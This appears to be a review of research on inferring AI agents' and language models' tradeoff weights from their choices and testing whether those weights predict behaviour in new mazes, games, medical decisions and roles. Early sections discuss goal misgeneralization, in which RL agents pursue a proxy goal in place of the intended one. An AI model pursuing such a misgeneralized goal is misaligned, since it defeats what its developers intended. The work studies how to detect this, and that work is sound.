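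In the lava maze, the researchers gave the agents three different weightings of the penalties for lava and for time. An agent trained only on that maze followed the best route under each weighting. The agent trained on many mazes was given the same weightings but could not act on them, and it wandered at random under all three. An observer who assumed it was competent would infer from its path that it gave little weight to either lava or time.

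General clumsiness adds noise but leaves the exchange rate unchanged, whereas a specific inability can distort it. If fog hides half the risk from the delivery agent's sensors, its apparent exchange rate falls from 5 minutes per point to 2.5, which looks like a loss of caution. The observer can check by giving the agent the correct risk figures. If the rate returns to 5, only the agent's perception had failed.

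Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test. They compare the average probability of the agent's path across the goals it might have with the average across policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation also shows which goals best explain a path, but it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

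The distinction between goal misgeneralization and lost competence matters for methods that inspect an agent before moving it to a new environment. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained with a goal and some lava in fixed positions. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had not learned the intended task, and it got stuck when the goal or lava moved. The study, which also appears in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents this as goal misgeneralization. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, it looks more like lost competence, because an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal.

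A model can also appear to have lost an ability that it still has. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports on a language model with two personas, Alice and Bob, each with its own set of prompts. Rewarding correct answers on Bob's prompts improved accuracy there but reduced it to 0% on Alice's, although both sets contained the same underlying questions. A measure of which persona the model adopted shifted almost entirely to Bob. The model still had the knowledge to answer Alice's prompts but was following a different policy.

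Inferred weights may change even when the agent's ultimate goal and competence stay the same. Teoh and colleagues searched for the weights that made their hopping robot score best on a fixed measure, based mainly on forward speed and not falling. On normal ground, the best weights emphasized speed. On slippery ground they balanced speed against keeping the body upright, and in a still harder environment they emphasized height and low effort. An observer might conclude that the robot's priorities had changed, when it was only using different means to the same end. Weights on means should therefore predict behavior in new environments less reliably than weights on ends do.

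### What to observe during training

Inferred weights can reveal a misgeneralized goal only if the observations include cases in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. Random sampling may miss these cases. If the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, a random sample of 100 levels has a 13% chance of including none of them, and an observer needs 149 levels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is better to build such levels deliberately and watch the agent in them without training on them, since training could change the goal being measured.

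If no such cases exist, the data support only a range of weights. In the coin game, the training levels are consistent with the coin having anywhere from none to all of the combined weight. Reporting that range would have warned the developers that the agent might ignore a coin placed elsewhere, whereas a single best estimate could have hidden that possibility.

The observer also has to include the right goals among the candidates. Someone who considered only the coin and the wall would have attributed the agent's behavior to the wall, and would have mispredicted its behavior once the wall became passable. Brown and Young's results are a reason to add goals from earlier stages of training, even if the latest stage never rewards them. Searching for high-regret levels can turn up candidates that nobody thought of.

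Each test also needs to check whether the agent is able to get what it passes up. In the coin game, this could be a level with a coin in the middle and no way to reach the end. If the agent collects the coin in this level but runs past it when the end is accessible, it can reach coins but prefers the end. If it doesn't collect the coin even in this level, it may be unable to recognize or reach the coin, or it may not value it. Training a separate copy of the agent with a reward for collecting coins would help to separate these explanations, because a copy that starts collecting them almost immediately probably had the skill already.

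## Language models answering more questions of the same kind

A researcher can ask a language model thousands of questions, reword them, reverse the order of the options, and hold back any of the answers for testing, which is much harder to do with commuters. Most of the evidence on language models therefore comes from the easier levels of testing, in which the model answers more questions of the kind used to fit its tradeoff weights.

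### Unseen pairs

The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs and fitted the Thurstonian model to the answers. They then added more pairs in batches, favoring pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. In most experiments, they gave the language model each prompt ten times.

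Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities by checking how well the fitted ranking predicted which outcome the model would favor in test comparisons. Accuracy rose with size across the 23 models, and a replication in June 2026 found a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled three outcomes at random, the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time.

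The test can only have covered new pairs of outcomes that already had fitted utilities, since a new outcome would have none. The paper doesn't state how many pairs it held out or how it chose them, which makes the accuracy hard to interpret. In a random pair, one outcome is often obviously better, while the pairs added in later batches were chosen to be close. The same utilities could predict choices much more accurately for random pairs than for close ones.

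The results also need a good baseline, and one candidate is how well another model's utilities predict the same choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger. If another model's utilities predict a model's choices almost as well as the model's own utilities do, the fit mostly reflects preferences that the two models share.

Combining the answers from both orders of each question made the held-out predictions much more accurate. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference, and the consistent choices at higher and lower amounts support this. But the combined forecast of 50% poorly predicts any single answer about the $3,000,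 because GPT-4o picks the first option every time.

### Unseen options

Researchers can use lotteries to test predictions about new options. Suppose a model's fitted utilities are 1.0 for receiving $100 and 0.2 for receiving nothing. If it values lotteries by their average utility, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.6. Mazeika and colleagues compared predictions like this with utilities they fitted to the model's choices about the lotteries themselves. The average error was smaller for larger models. They found the same trend for events with unstated probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates winning. These tests cover only new combinations of outcomes that already have utilities.

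A second method could score any outcome. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processes a description of that outcome. In the larger models, the probes accounted for choices nearly as well as separately fitted utilities did. The researchers report accuracy on test data but don't state whether they left whole outcomes out of training, so the probes may not have been tested on unfamiliar outcomes.

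*Utility Engineering* also claims that retrained utilities generalize to new scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having one language model answer each question as six different Americans, with profiles drawn from census data. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's answers. Training raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

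The data consisted of 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, and 80% of the questions were used for training. The data were apparently split by question rather than by outcome. If the split was random, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test again covered new pairs of outcomes already seen in training. The other evidence for generalization is that the model's political bias visibly decreased on a set of US policy proposals. That would be a harder test if the proposals were absent from the training data, but the paper doesn't report whether they were.

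### Regular answers and utility maximization

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from the museum fire, with the utilities fitted to forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. The researchers held out the free-text answers when fitting the utilities, but not the options themselves. Whether 60% is impressive depends on the number of possible answers, which the paper doesn't give, and on how well a simple rule would do. For example, a model that always chose the most famous painting would also give answers that matched its utilities.

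Critics objected that a random utility model fitted to multiple-choice answers has little to do with what people usually mean by utility maximization. They wanted to see an AI act consistently with one utility function in very different agentic settings, where its actions have at least some real consequences. Ideally, that function would match the one inferred from its multiple-choice answers. They saw no reason to expect a language model's stated preferences to match its revealed ones, since the two often differ in people.

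One defender replied that the only way to make a language model act is to ask it which action to take, as the experiment did. The critics answered that a model's answer to a question is only a stated preference, not one revealed by action. In their paper, Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as measuring stated preferences and offer the free-text results as evidence that models use their utilities to make decisions.

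Although an agent's actions are also text produced in response to a prompt, that prompt can be very different from a multiple-choice question, and a model may respond to the two differently. So even if the utilities accurately predict a model's answers to more multiple-choice questions, that can't show whether they also predict its actions.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models two tasks at a time. Each model had to name one and then start work on it, so the choice had a consequence. The models chose between questions from the website Quora in one experiment and between professional tasks from 44 occupations in another. To save money, the researchers cut off responses to the professional tasks at 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models didn't know this when they chose.

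Wang and colleagues fitted a logit model with a separate utility for each option and a bonus for the option's position. The gap between the models' most and least popular types of question typically exceeded 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and a 600-point gap implies a 97% chance of choosing the higher-rated option. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79, so another model's ranking would be a strong baseline here too.

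More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias. For the professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Weaker models may therefore have seemed less coherent about professional tasks mainly because they tended to pick whichever task appeared in a particular position.

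The researchers also estimated weights on features of the questions, which would allow predictions about new questions. On average, a question gained 204 Elo points if a highly helpful answer was possible and lost 310 if an honest answer was likely to upset the user. A question with both features should therefore lose to an otherwise identical question with neither about 65% of the time. But someone has to decide which features a new question has before making that forecast. The 20 models labeled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Effects estimated from each model's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with effects estimated from the majority's labels.

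One experiment found a weight on length that depended on the task. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some jobs were tedious (sorting, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and others were creative (writing metaphors, crossword clues and joke acronyms). For the same amount of text, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the job was tedious. A weight on length fitted to choices about metaphors would therefore underestimate how often such a model avoids a long sorting job.

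This design partly addresses the critics' objection, because the model's choice determines what it does next. But the model still chooses between two listed options, and it isn't clear that a longer or duller task is any worse for a language model. Wang and colleagues argue that the task itself is the stake, as money is in experiments with people.

### Economic content and irrelevant features

Language models have an advantage over people as subjects for a random utility model, because researchers can sometimes observe the utilities directly. Before producing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the scores determine the probabilities through the same formula as the logit rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this to study how twelve models trade investment returns against risk. Each model chose between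 portfolios by answering with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the scores of the letters, and for the other five they mostly relied on repeated answers. They described each portfolio's utility as

V = m − β(m² + s²)

where m is the expected return in percent, s is its standard deviation, and β is the weight on risk relative to return.

The models responded coherently to risk and return. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it every time. Rankings from separate pairs were almost always consistent with each other, and even the worst model was consistent in 86% of the relevant sets of three. All twelve models were averse to risk, though β varied nearly fourfold among them.

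The models did much worse at ignoring irrelevant features. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favored one position. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. A score of 0.12 on a single comparison would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

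Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that the position bias affects choices between portfolios that differ. This contradicts their main text, which says that the bias has no economic consequence because it affects choices only between identical portfolios. They showed the seven public models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal value under the fitted model. Pairs near indifference reveal an exchange rate most precisely, so the bias is strongest where it can most distort the estimate.

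Buchanan and Foster therefore averaged over both orders before estimating β. They also repeated the estimates with randomly selected portfolio pairs and with two other wordings. One was a compact list of figures, and the other used near-synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". The table shows β in thousandths.

| Model | Original | Random pairs, same wording | Compact list | Near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
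| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Selecting different pairs changed β by at most 12% when the wording stayed fixed. A new wording changed it by a third or more in five of the seven models. These are repeated estimates, not held-out predictions, but they suggest that success on new pairs is weak evidence of success on a new wording.

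Changing the wording can have a large effect on predicted choices. For example, suppose the choice is between a safe portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, and a risky one with a 12% return and a 45% standard deviation. Ignoring position, the fitted values for Qwen 3 14B imply that it chooses the safe portfolio 61% of the time under the original wording, 73% with the compact list and 26% with the near-synonyms. The order of the portfolios has an even larger effect. With the model's average position bonus included, the predicted rate under the original wording is 86% when the safe portfolio comes first and 28% when it comes second.

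Letting models reason before they answered did not solve the problem. Buchanan and Foster tested four models this way. The position bonus grew in three and changed direction in the fourth. The inferred β fell by more than 40% in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two.

Buchanan and Foster explicitly held out pairs for only two models, both fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one to follow a β of 4.5 thousandths and the other a β of 0.1 thousandths. From the held-out pairs, they estimated β at 4.56 and 0.087 thousandths. This shows that the method can recover a known weight when a model follows the assumed formula, and that training can make a model follow the formula on new pairs.

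### When the model may decline to choose

Except for the free-text questions, all the experiments so far required the models to pick an option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

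The researchers left neutral answers out when they ranked the 16 values, and this changed the rankings considerably. They compared each model's ranking from abstract questions with its ranking from forced choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two was about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and about 0.2 when they forced a choice. The model and the dilemmas were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent gap between the model's stated and revealed values came from answers it gave only because it had to pick something.

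When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. One reason is that few choices remained. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that declines to choose in 90% of them leaves only 12 comparisons to rank all the values. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models' priorities conflict.

The neutral answers are still a problem for prediction, because an AI in use can often decline to choose or ask the user for more information. Weights fitted to forced choices don't give a probability of its doing either. But if the weights measure how strongly a model prefers one option, they could be used to predict neutral answers, which should be most common where the two options' utilities are close. Researchers could check this on held-out pairs.

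### Descriptions and information about the user

Even a single attribute's weight can depend on how much text describes it. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three language models choose between hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in price and six other attributes, including the view, the cancellation policy and access to the hotel's club. They fitted a logit model to 240 choices and calculated how much each language model would pay for each attribute.

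Llama 3.3 70B would pay 1,874 Hong Kong dollars a night for club access, compared with 437 for guests in an earlier human study. The prompt mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, and when Reusens and colleagues removed this detail, the figure fell to 864. At an extra HK$1,000 for an otherwise identical room, the model would usually choose club access based on the first figure, but usually wouldn't based on the second. A longer description of the harbor view, with sunsets and beautiful boats, roughly doubled the view's value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama. Extra detail can be real information about a room, but a hotel could also use it to influence an AI travel agent.

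Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and lowered Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193, while Gemini's fell only from HK$264 to HK$241. Some of these changes may be estimation error, since GPT-4o's preference for the view was not statistically significant before the swap. Paraphrasing also affected Llama most and Gemini least. Quoting prices in US dollars generally made less difference.

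Reusens and colleagues wanted to explain the choices rather than forecast them, so they didn't hold any out. Their design would have made a good held-out test easy. Each of the 480 possible rooms appeared in exactly one choice, so any held-out choice would have been between two rooms that appeared nowhere else in the data. Such a test could have shown how much the unstable values matter for predicting which room a model books.

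Information about the user had the largest effects. After three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the value of club access was 6 to 10 times higher than without examples. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's fitted value for club access reached HK$92,562 a night. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so this figure is far outside the range of the data and mainly shows that price barely affected Gemini's choices. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room.

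These changes show that weights fitted without information about the user can't predict the choices a model makes when it has that information. The models may still have stable preferences, since a good travel agent should respond to information like this. Weights that depend on the user might do better, and researchers could test them on users whose budgets and past bookings were absent from the fitting data.

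## Language models moved to a different task or role

A company that uses a language model to book hotels may also have it divide a travel budget among employees. Both jobs involve trading money against people's comfort, but weights fitted to the model's choices in one help predict its choices in the other only if it makes that tradeoff at a similar rate in both. Researchers have tested whether such rates stay similar by moving models between questionnaires, games, medical decisions and roles.

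### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured the preferences of three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models answered 15 sets of questions, ten of which came from earlier research on people. In some sets, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and sending them to an environmental cause.

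The same models also played three games with a partner. Each player received ten tokens per round, for up to five rounds, and picked a number from 0 to 10:

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, so the contributor loses while the pair usually gains.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
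- In the shared-resource game, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting a common resource. Too much total effort lowers both players' returns and can make the resource collapse.

The partner was a simple program that followed a rule given in the prompt, such as copying the model's previous move. The moves also changed an environmental score, which never added to anyone's tokens.

Because the questionnaires and the games involve the same objectives, Abels and colleagues could use one utility function for both. Apart from a constant factor, it is

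U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here X is the model's tokens, Y is the other player's tokens and E is the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e apply to money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The number a is the share of m that goes to the other player's tokens. An agent with a = 0 values only its own tokens, and one with a = 0.5 values both players' tokens equally.

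A model that contributes little may put little weight on its partner's tokens, or it may have failed to think ahead to later rounds. To avoid mistaking one for the other, Abels and colleagues estimated the weights jointly with five parameters for imperfect decisions. Two describe how steeply the model discounts later rounds and how often it ignores them altogether. The other three describe how consistently it picks the better moves, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. Each game had 500 scenarios with different payoffs, partners and environmental stakes, and the models played 100 of them ten times, which helped show how consistent they were. The researchers caution that joint estimation may still not uniquely separate preferences from errors.

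Without any instructions about priorities, the models looked much more generous in the questionnaires than in the games. For all three, the estimate of a was about 0.5 in the questionnaires and close to 0 in every game. The weight on the environment was also high in the questionnaires and lower in the games, with a value of almost zero in the shared-resource game.

A difference this large in *a* can reverse a prediction. Suppose each token a model contributes in a one-round public goods game returns 0.7 tokens to the model and gives its partner 0.8. If we ignore inequality and the environment, contributing is worthwhile when *a* is above about 0.27, so an agent with *a* = 0.5 should contribute all ten tokens and one with *a* = 0 should contribute none.

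Abels and colleagues then used the parameters fitted to the questionnaires to predict moves in the final round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than the parameters predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

It is less clear that the models' priorities changed. The recipient in a questionnaire does nothing, while the partner in a game follows a known rule, and a model might treat that partner more like a program than a person. The environmental outcomes are tokens for an organization or for retiring emission permits in the questionnaires, but points on an abstract scale in the games, so the two weights could differ even if the model's values are stable. Abels and colleagues also used only one description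 of each game, so wording could account for part of the gap. Whatever the reason, someone who had only the questionnaire results would have expected the models to play more generously.

### From one game to another

The games predicted each other better. For this test, Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 personas, short descriptions of what to care about. One tells the model to care only about its own tokens, for example, and another tells it to care equally about its own tokens and the environment. One persona has no priorities, so only the other 23 have target weights.

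The estimated weights broadly followed the targets, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the questionnaires. These correlations are high partly because the personas differ so much. Intermediate priorities were harder to tell apart. Personas with target money weights of one third and one half had almost the same average estimated weight in the games, 0.471 and 0.484.

A persona that cares only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1 in every task. Averaged over the three models, its weight was 0.945 in the questionnaires, 0.879 in the public goods game, 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.423 in the shared-resource game. If all the remaining weight were on money, one environmental unit would be worth about 7 tokens in the public goods game, 66 in the collective-risk game and 0.7 in the shared-resource game. The persona should then give up two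 tokens for one environmental unit in the first two games but refuse in the third.

The figure may be low partly because the shared-resource game provides little evidence about the player's weights. Restraint in that game can both protect the environment and raise the player's own earnings, so concern for either can lead to the same moves, much as the coin and the end of the level coincided in CoinRun. When choices provide little evidence about a weight, the estimate stays near the researchers' starting assumption, which gives the environment an average weight of one third.

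Abels and colleagues took the parameters fitted in one game, recalculated the value of each move under another game's rules, and predicted the model's moves there without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a baseline agent that has the persona's intended weights and acts on them almost perfectly. In most cases, the transferred parameters were at least as accurate as the baseline, and they were always more accurate when the new game was the collective-risk game. They were slightly less accurate for Qwen in transfers to the shared-resource game and for Muse in the transfer from that game to the public goods game.

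The transferred parameters also had a lower log-loss in every case, but the size of this advantage mainly reflects the baseline's overconfidence. In the tests within a single game, Abels and colleagues set the baseline's consistency so high that, by their formulas, one move that leaves a selfish agent a single token worse off adds about 1,000 to the total log-loss. If one move in a hundred were like this, the baseline's average log-loss would be about 10, compared with 2.4 for guessing at random among the eleven moves. The transferred parameters also did better every time on a ranked score, which gives partial credit for near misses and is much less sensitive to overconfidence.

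The decision-error parameters moved to the new game along with the weights, so any improvement in prediction cannot be attributed to the weights alone. A model that tends to repeat its last move may do so in every game, and knowing this would improve predictions even if the weights were useless. The cross-game test could have separated the two effects by checking whether the inferred weights still predict better than the persona's intended weights when both are combined with the transferred error parameters, but it did not include this comparison. Abels and colleagues made a similar comparison within each game, fixing the weights at their intended values and refitting only the error parameters. The fully fitted model predicted held-out scenarios better on all six of their measures, so the inferred weights did help within a game.

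How well the parameters transferred also depended on which game they came from. Parameters from the collective-risk game predicted each of the other two games better than parameters from the remaining game did, for all three models and on all six measures. The researchers suggest that the collective-risk game resembles both of the others, because contributing immediately lowers a player's own payoff, as in the public goods game, and enough contributions can prevent a shared loss, as restraint can in the shared-resource game. Moving parameters from the shared-resource game to the public goods game worked worst, with poorer calibration than the baseline and poorer predictions of payoffs and environmental effects.

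These transfer results cover only models with a persona, and both games used the same persona prompt. The evidence for a model without instructions is more limited. The estimate of a for that model was close to 0 in all three games, which suggests a stable tradeoff between its own tokens and its partner's. But its environmental weight was higher in the collective-risk game than in the shared-resource game, so a forecast based on that weight would have been less reliable.

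### New information in a medical decision

A model's exchange rates can shift even when the task stays the same and the prompt only adds information. In the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, four models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic, with the option of deferring the decision. The researchers separately asked each model for the probability, p, that the patient had the condition. Each decision then has an expected cost:

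- diagnosing the condition costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm;
- ruling it out costs p × the cost of a missed illness;
- deferring has a fixed cost.

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. The model should rule out the condition when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it when the probability is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues estimated the three penalties that best explained each model's decisions. The ratios between them didn't depend on very precise probabilities. Adding random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average typically changed the ratios by no more than 2.5%.

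Yamin and colleagues also asked the models how heavily to weigh each error, once in general and once for specific patients. The table shows how often each set of weights implied the decision the model made. In the last column, the prompt also gave the model the true probability of the condition, and the researchers refitted the weights.

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported, general | Self-reported, per patient | Refitted, with true probability |
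|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, compared with 24% to 60% for the self-reported ones. Agreement was not measured on held-out decisions, which favors the fitted costs, but with only three costs to estimate, overfitting is probably a small problem. A bigger problem is the lack of a simple baseline. Under the basic prompt, models deferred almost every time in some settings, and a rule of always deferring would match nearly all of those decisions. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 98.6% agreement on diabetes, but such a high score is impressive only if the model's decisions varied.

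The averages also don't show that in four of the 16 combinations of model and condition, at least one kind of self-report matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximizes the probability of the observed decisions, not the number of matches. The models were asked what the costs should be, so a model could answer sincerely without describing how it makes its own decisions.

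Yamin and colleagues made two forecasts, both about the effect of adding something to the prompt. For each, they simulated an agent with the model's beliefs and fitted costs, changed only the part the addition was meant to change, and calculated how much the total cost of its decisions would fall. They then compared the predicted fall with the actual one.

In the first forecast, the prompt specified which costs the model should use. The simulated agent kept its beliefs and adopted the new costs, and the predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. The errors arose partly because the models didn't fully adopt the specified costs. Their cost ratios usually moved toward the target, but GPT-5's moved away from it in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

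In the second forecast, the prompt supplied the true probability of the condition, so the agent updated its beliefs but kept its fitted costs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, so actual improvements tended to be slightly smaller where the predicted ones were larger.

The second forecast tests the weights more strictly. In the first, the fitted costs affect only the simulated decisions before the prompt changes, because the agent uses the stated costs afterward. The second works only if the fitted costs still apply once the model knows the probability, and they did not. When the prompt included a probability, the models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. Suppose a model had deferred so often that its fitted cost of deferring was just 0.02, with the other costs as in the earlier example. If those costs still applied, it would keep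 deferring unless the probability was below 0.5% or above 98%.

The question's format may have contributed to this. A model deferred by answering "No" when asked whether it could make a decision. A probability in the prompt may make the model more likely to answer "Yes", regardless of how heavily it weighs each kind of error.

When Yamin and colleagues refitted the costs to the decisions that followed each prompt, the correlations rose to 0.91 for stated costs and 0.75 for true probabilities. The refitted costs were estimated from the same decisions they were meant to predict, so these correlations don't measure forecasting accuracy. They do show that, under each prompt, some set of costs describes the models' behavior fairly well. The high agreement in the last column of the table also supports this. The models were quite consistent in both settings, but their tradeoff weights differed between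 the two, so a good fit in one setting did not guarantee a good fit in the other.

### Participant, player or adviser

Changing a model's role can have a similar effect. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve study, tested ten models on the dictator game, in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so a purely selfish Player A should offer nothing. The prompt either addressed the model as a direct participant, told a story and asked the model to play Player A, or asked it to advise Player A.

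The table gives the estimated share that several models offered or recommended when the prompt didn't ask for their reasons.

| Model | Adviser | Direct participant | Role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

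Offers barely changed with the size of the pot, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign of consistent preferences. They described those preferences with a standard model of inequality aversion, in which the value of offering a share p is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

The weight α measures dislike of keeping more than the other player gets, and β measures dislike of keeping less. As the offered share p rises toward one half, each extra unit offered lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and reduces the α penalty by 2α. The best offer is therefore an even split if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Most of the fitted values implied a stronger aversion to inequality than researchers usually find in people.

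For Mistral Small 3.1, α is about 1.5, so the best offer is half the pot in every role. That is close to what the model offered as Player A but far above what it recommended as an adviser, so a forecast of its advice based on its own play would have failed. The low recommendation doesn't necessarily mean that the model valued fairness less as an adviser, since an adviser may put the client's interests first.

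The models also kept more for themselves when the decision was presented as something other than a division of money, such as a currency exchange. Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues used profiles of fictional Americans, such as a warm and slightly competitive secretary, which don't specify how the person would split a pot of money. The personas that Abels and colleagues used in the three games produced large differences, but they stated their priorities outright. How far a persona changes a model's weights may therefore depend on how directly it mentions the tradeoff.

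The study's second task was a job search, in which a model repeatedly decides whether to accept a wage or wait for a better one. Cook and colleagues used these decisions to infer how much the model discounts the future. The choices were harder to reconcile with stable preferences than those in the dictator game, and the inferred preferences were more fragile. Because the job search measures patience and the dictator game measures fairness, this doesn't test whether weights carry over from one task to the other. It does suggest that a utility description can work well when models make a single decision and less well when the same models make a sequence of decisions.

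### Reading a persona's preferences from inside the model

If a model's preferences change with its role, a predictor that changes with them would help. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the internal activity of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks, such as math problems and requests for fiction, and estimated a utility for each task from the model's choices. They then trained a linear probe, as in *Utility Engineering*, on the model's internal activity after it read a task but before it began to answer.

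Gilg and colleagues tested their probes on tasks kept entirely out of the training data. The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left out an entire topic, such as coding, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87. In both tests, the probes beat a baseline that used a separate model's representation of the text, so they picked up more than that baseline could learn from the content of the tasks.

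The models were in their normal role as a helpful assistant during all of this training. The researchers then gave Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist and an evil character. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so predicting its choices from the assistant's would be slightly worse than chance. The unchanged probe, applied to Gemma's internal activity while it played the evil persona, had a correlation of +0.243 with that persona's utilities.

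The probe transferred to the evil persona, but weakly. If the scores and utilities were normally distributed, the probe would correctly predict which of two random tasks the evil persona values more about 58% of the time, while the assistant's own utilities would be right about 45% of the time. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the seven roles and tested it on the other six. Every probe predicted each of the other roles' preferences better than the training role's utilities did.

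The probe was much better at tracking small, specific changes. When a prompt included a statement that the model adored or hated cheese, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was 0.88 when a prompt combined conflicting preferences, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of math before a math problem about cheese. Such prompts don't specify how to weigh the two preferences, so the probe was tracking more than obedience to the prompt.

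To check whether the probe measures something that causes the choices, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity along the direction the probe had learned, raising it for one task and lowering it for the other. The model chose a given task about 99% of the time when they favored that task and about 1% of the time when they favored the other. With the other personas, the averages were about 95% and 5%. The researchers could also make the evil persona choose helpful tasks. The same intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

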